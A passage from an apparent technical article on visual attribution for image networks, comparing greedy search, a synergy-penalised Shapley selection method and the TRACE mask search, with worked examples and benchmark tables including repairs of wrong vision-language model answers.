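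A separate search for deletion started with the complete image and hid the patch that lowered the score most. Hiding 10% of the patches this way reduced accuracy to 16%, compared with about 79% when Grad-CAM chose the patches. In a photograph of a duck on the sea, the search that revealed patches chose some of the duck and some of the water, while the search that hid patches chose only the duck. Both results can be correct, because a few patches of water may help the network recognise a duck in a nearly empty image without being necessary when the whole duck is visible.

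Greedy search has trouble with regions that raise the score only when they are all present. In the dog example, it picks the ball first, so like any ranking that starts with the ball, it misses the best pair, {A, B}. Adding the background or either half of the face next leaves the score at 0.1, so the scores don't favor the face.

### Penalising regions that share credit

Another way to avoid redundant choices is to keep the Shapley values but correct for overlap when selecting regions. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of allocating indivisible items, so choosing ten regions of an image is like allocating ten seats in a parliament.

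Suppose three regions together add 2 to the score and two other regions together add 1. The Shapley values are 0.67 for each of the first three and 0.5 for each of the other two. If we choose the three regions with the highest values, we select only the first set and miss the evidence in the second.

The method of Czarnecki and colleagues uses a measure of how much credit two regions share:

synergy(i, j) = Σ I(T) / |T|²

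The sum runs over all sets T that contain both regions. The method first scales the Shapley values so that they add up to the number of regions to choose, then selects the region with the highest value. A selected region counts as 1, so if its value is below 1, the method subtracts the difference from the values of the regions that have synergy with it. In the example, the first choice lowers the values of the other two members of its set from 0.67 to 0.5. The final selection has two regions from the first set and one from the second.

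Czarnecki and colleagues tried this on a photograph of a brown bear divided into 247 superpixels, from which they selected ten. When they chose by Shapley value alone, seven of the ten were on the bear's shoulders. With the penalty at half strength, the selection was more spread out, and its total Shapley value was 27% lower and its total synergy 67% lower. They estimated the values from 50,000 samples, and each thousand took about an hour to collect on a supercomputer.

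Low synergy is a questionable aim for images, although a more varied selection might be easier to understand. Positive joint effects come from regions that depend on each other, so the penalty can separate regions that belong together. Suppose an image contains two dog faces. The first adds 1.1 to a logit only if both of its halves, A and B, are visible, and the second adds 0.9 only if both E and F are visible. The Shapley values are 0.55 for A and B and 0.45 for E and F. To choose two regions, the method selects A and subtracts a penalty of 0.45 from B, which falls to 0.10. It then selects E or F. The result is half of each face, which adds nothing to the logit, while A and B together would add 1.1. Halving the penalty doesn't help, because B still falls to 0.325, below the 0.45 for E and F.

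This method is better suited to showing which regions deserve credit than to finding a group that the network recognises, because part of a group, such as half a face, can't necessarily stand in for the whole.

### Searching for a whole set

TRACE (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*) avoids the weakness of greedy search by testing complete sets of regions from the start. It divides the image into about 64 superpixels and searches for the best mask with a fixed number of visible regions, eight for classifiers.

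Every region starts with the same chance of selection. In each round, TRACE draws 32 random masks with exactly eight visible regions, runs the model on each, and keeps the seven with the highest scores. It then raises the probability of selecting the regions that appear often in those seven and draws the next 32 masks. After five rounds, which take at most 160 runs, it returns the best mask it has tested. The dog example has only six possible pairs, so a search for the best pair would almost certainly test {A, B}.

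On a real image, there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight of 64 regions, so TRACE's success depends on how the evidence is arranged. Suppose the score is zero unless a particular pair of regions is visible. A random mask has a 1.4% chance of containing the pair, and there is an 89% chance that at least one of 160 random masks contains it. For a particular set of three regions, the chance that at least one mask contains it falls to 19%. TRACE can improve on these odds only if part of the evidence already raises the score. If every mask in a round scores zero, the seven it keeps are no better than the others and don't help guide the search.

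To rank all regions, Gu and colleagues placed those in the resulting mask first, then ordered the rest by greedy search. The table compares this method with plain greedy search on photographs that the networks classified correctly. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, is used here as a classifier.

| Network | Insertion, greedy | Insertion, TRACE first | Deletion, greedy | Deletion, TRACE first |
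|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, vision transformer (100 images) | 0.839 | 0.872 | 0.108 | 0.120 |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 0.668 | 0.685 | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.841 | 0.848 | 0.130 | 0.142 |

TRACE improved insertion and worsened deletion on all three networks. We would expect this because it searches for regions that are enough to produce a high score and never tests the effect of removing them. Starting with eight regions does not alone explain the gain on insertion. On the same 100 images, starting with eight random regions gave an insertion score of about 0.826, worse than plain greedy search.

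Gu and colleagues also tested CoPAIR, which merges neighbouring superpixels into larger groups and tests these groups singly and in pairs. On CLIP's ResNet-101 it reached an insertion area of 0.704, ahead of TRACE. Gu and colleagues suggest that this network responds better to broad areas than to small scattered pieces. If so, the best group size depends on the network as well as the image.

### Repairing wrong answers

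TRACE's other use is to return the mask itself. Gu and colleagues tested this on two vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. They used questions the models had answered wrongly from RePOPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a certain object is in a photograph. For each question, they searched for the ten regions that best supported the right answer, hid everything else, and checked whether the model now answered correctly.

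| Method | Runs per question | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, one mask | about 165 | 255 of 270 | 288 of 300 |
| CoPAIR, one mask | about 140 | 228 of 270 | 248 of 300 |
| Greedy search, any step of the ranking | about 4,100 to 4,200 | 268 of 270 | 298 of 300 |

Greedy search repaired more answers than TRACE, but it took about 25 times as many runs and could succeed at any step of its ranking, while TRACE had only one attempt. TRACE is the better choice for a model that takes a lot of compute to run.

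The mask may not explain the original mistake. The search needs the right answer as an input, and it selects whichever regions make that answer most probable. If a model wrongly reports a dog, hiding most of the photograph may be enough to change its answer to "no". A random mask of the same size, or an empty image, would be a useful control. Searching for the regions that support the wrong answer, then checking whether hiding them changes it, would be a more direct way to explain the mistake.

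The masks also depend on how many regions the user asks for. Gu and colleagues found that the top four regions from a search for six shared, on average, only 43% of their regions with the result of a search for four. The overlap was 37% between the top eight from a search for 16 and the result of a search for eight. Larger masks therefore don't just add regions to smaller ones. Some of this variation could be chance, since each search tests only a tiny share of the possible masks. Many different sets could also produce almost the same score, in which case a user shouldn't treat any one of them as the evidence the network relies on. Repeating the search at the same size with different random draws would help separate these explanations.

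Groups within a search result can also be scored exactly. Eight regions have only 256 masks, so running the network once on each, with the rest of the image hidden, gives every joint effect among them. A user could then see whether the network requires all eight regions or responds to a smaller group of them. But these effects would describe a photograph with seven eighths of its regions missing, and a network with missingness bias might respond quite differently when the rest is visible.
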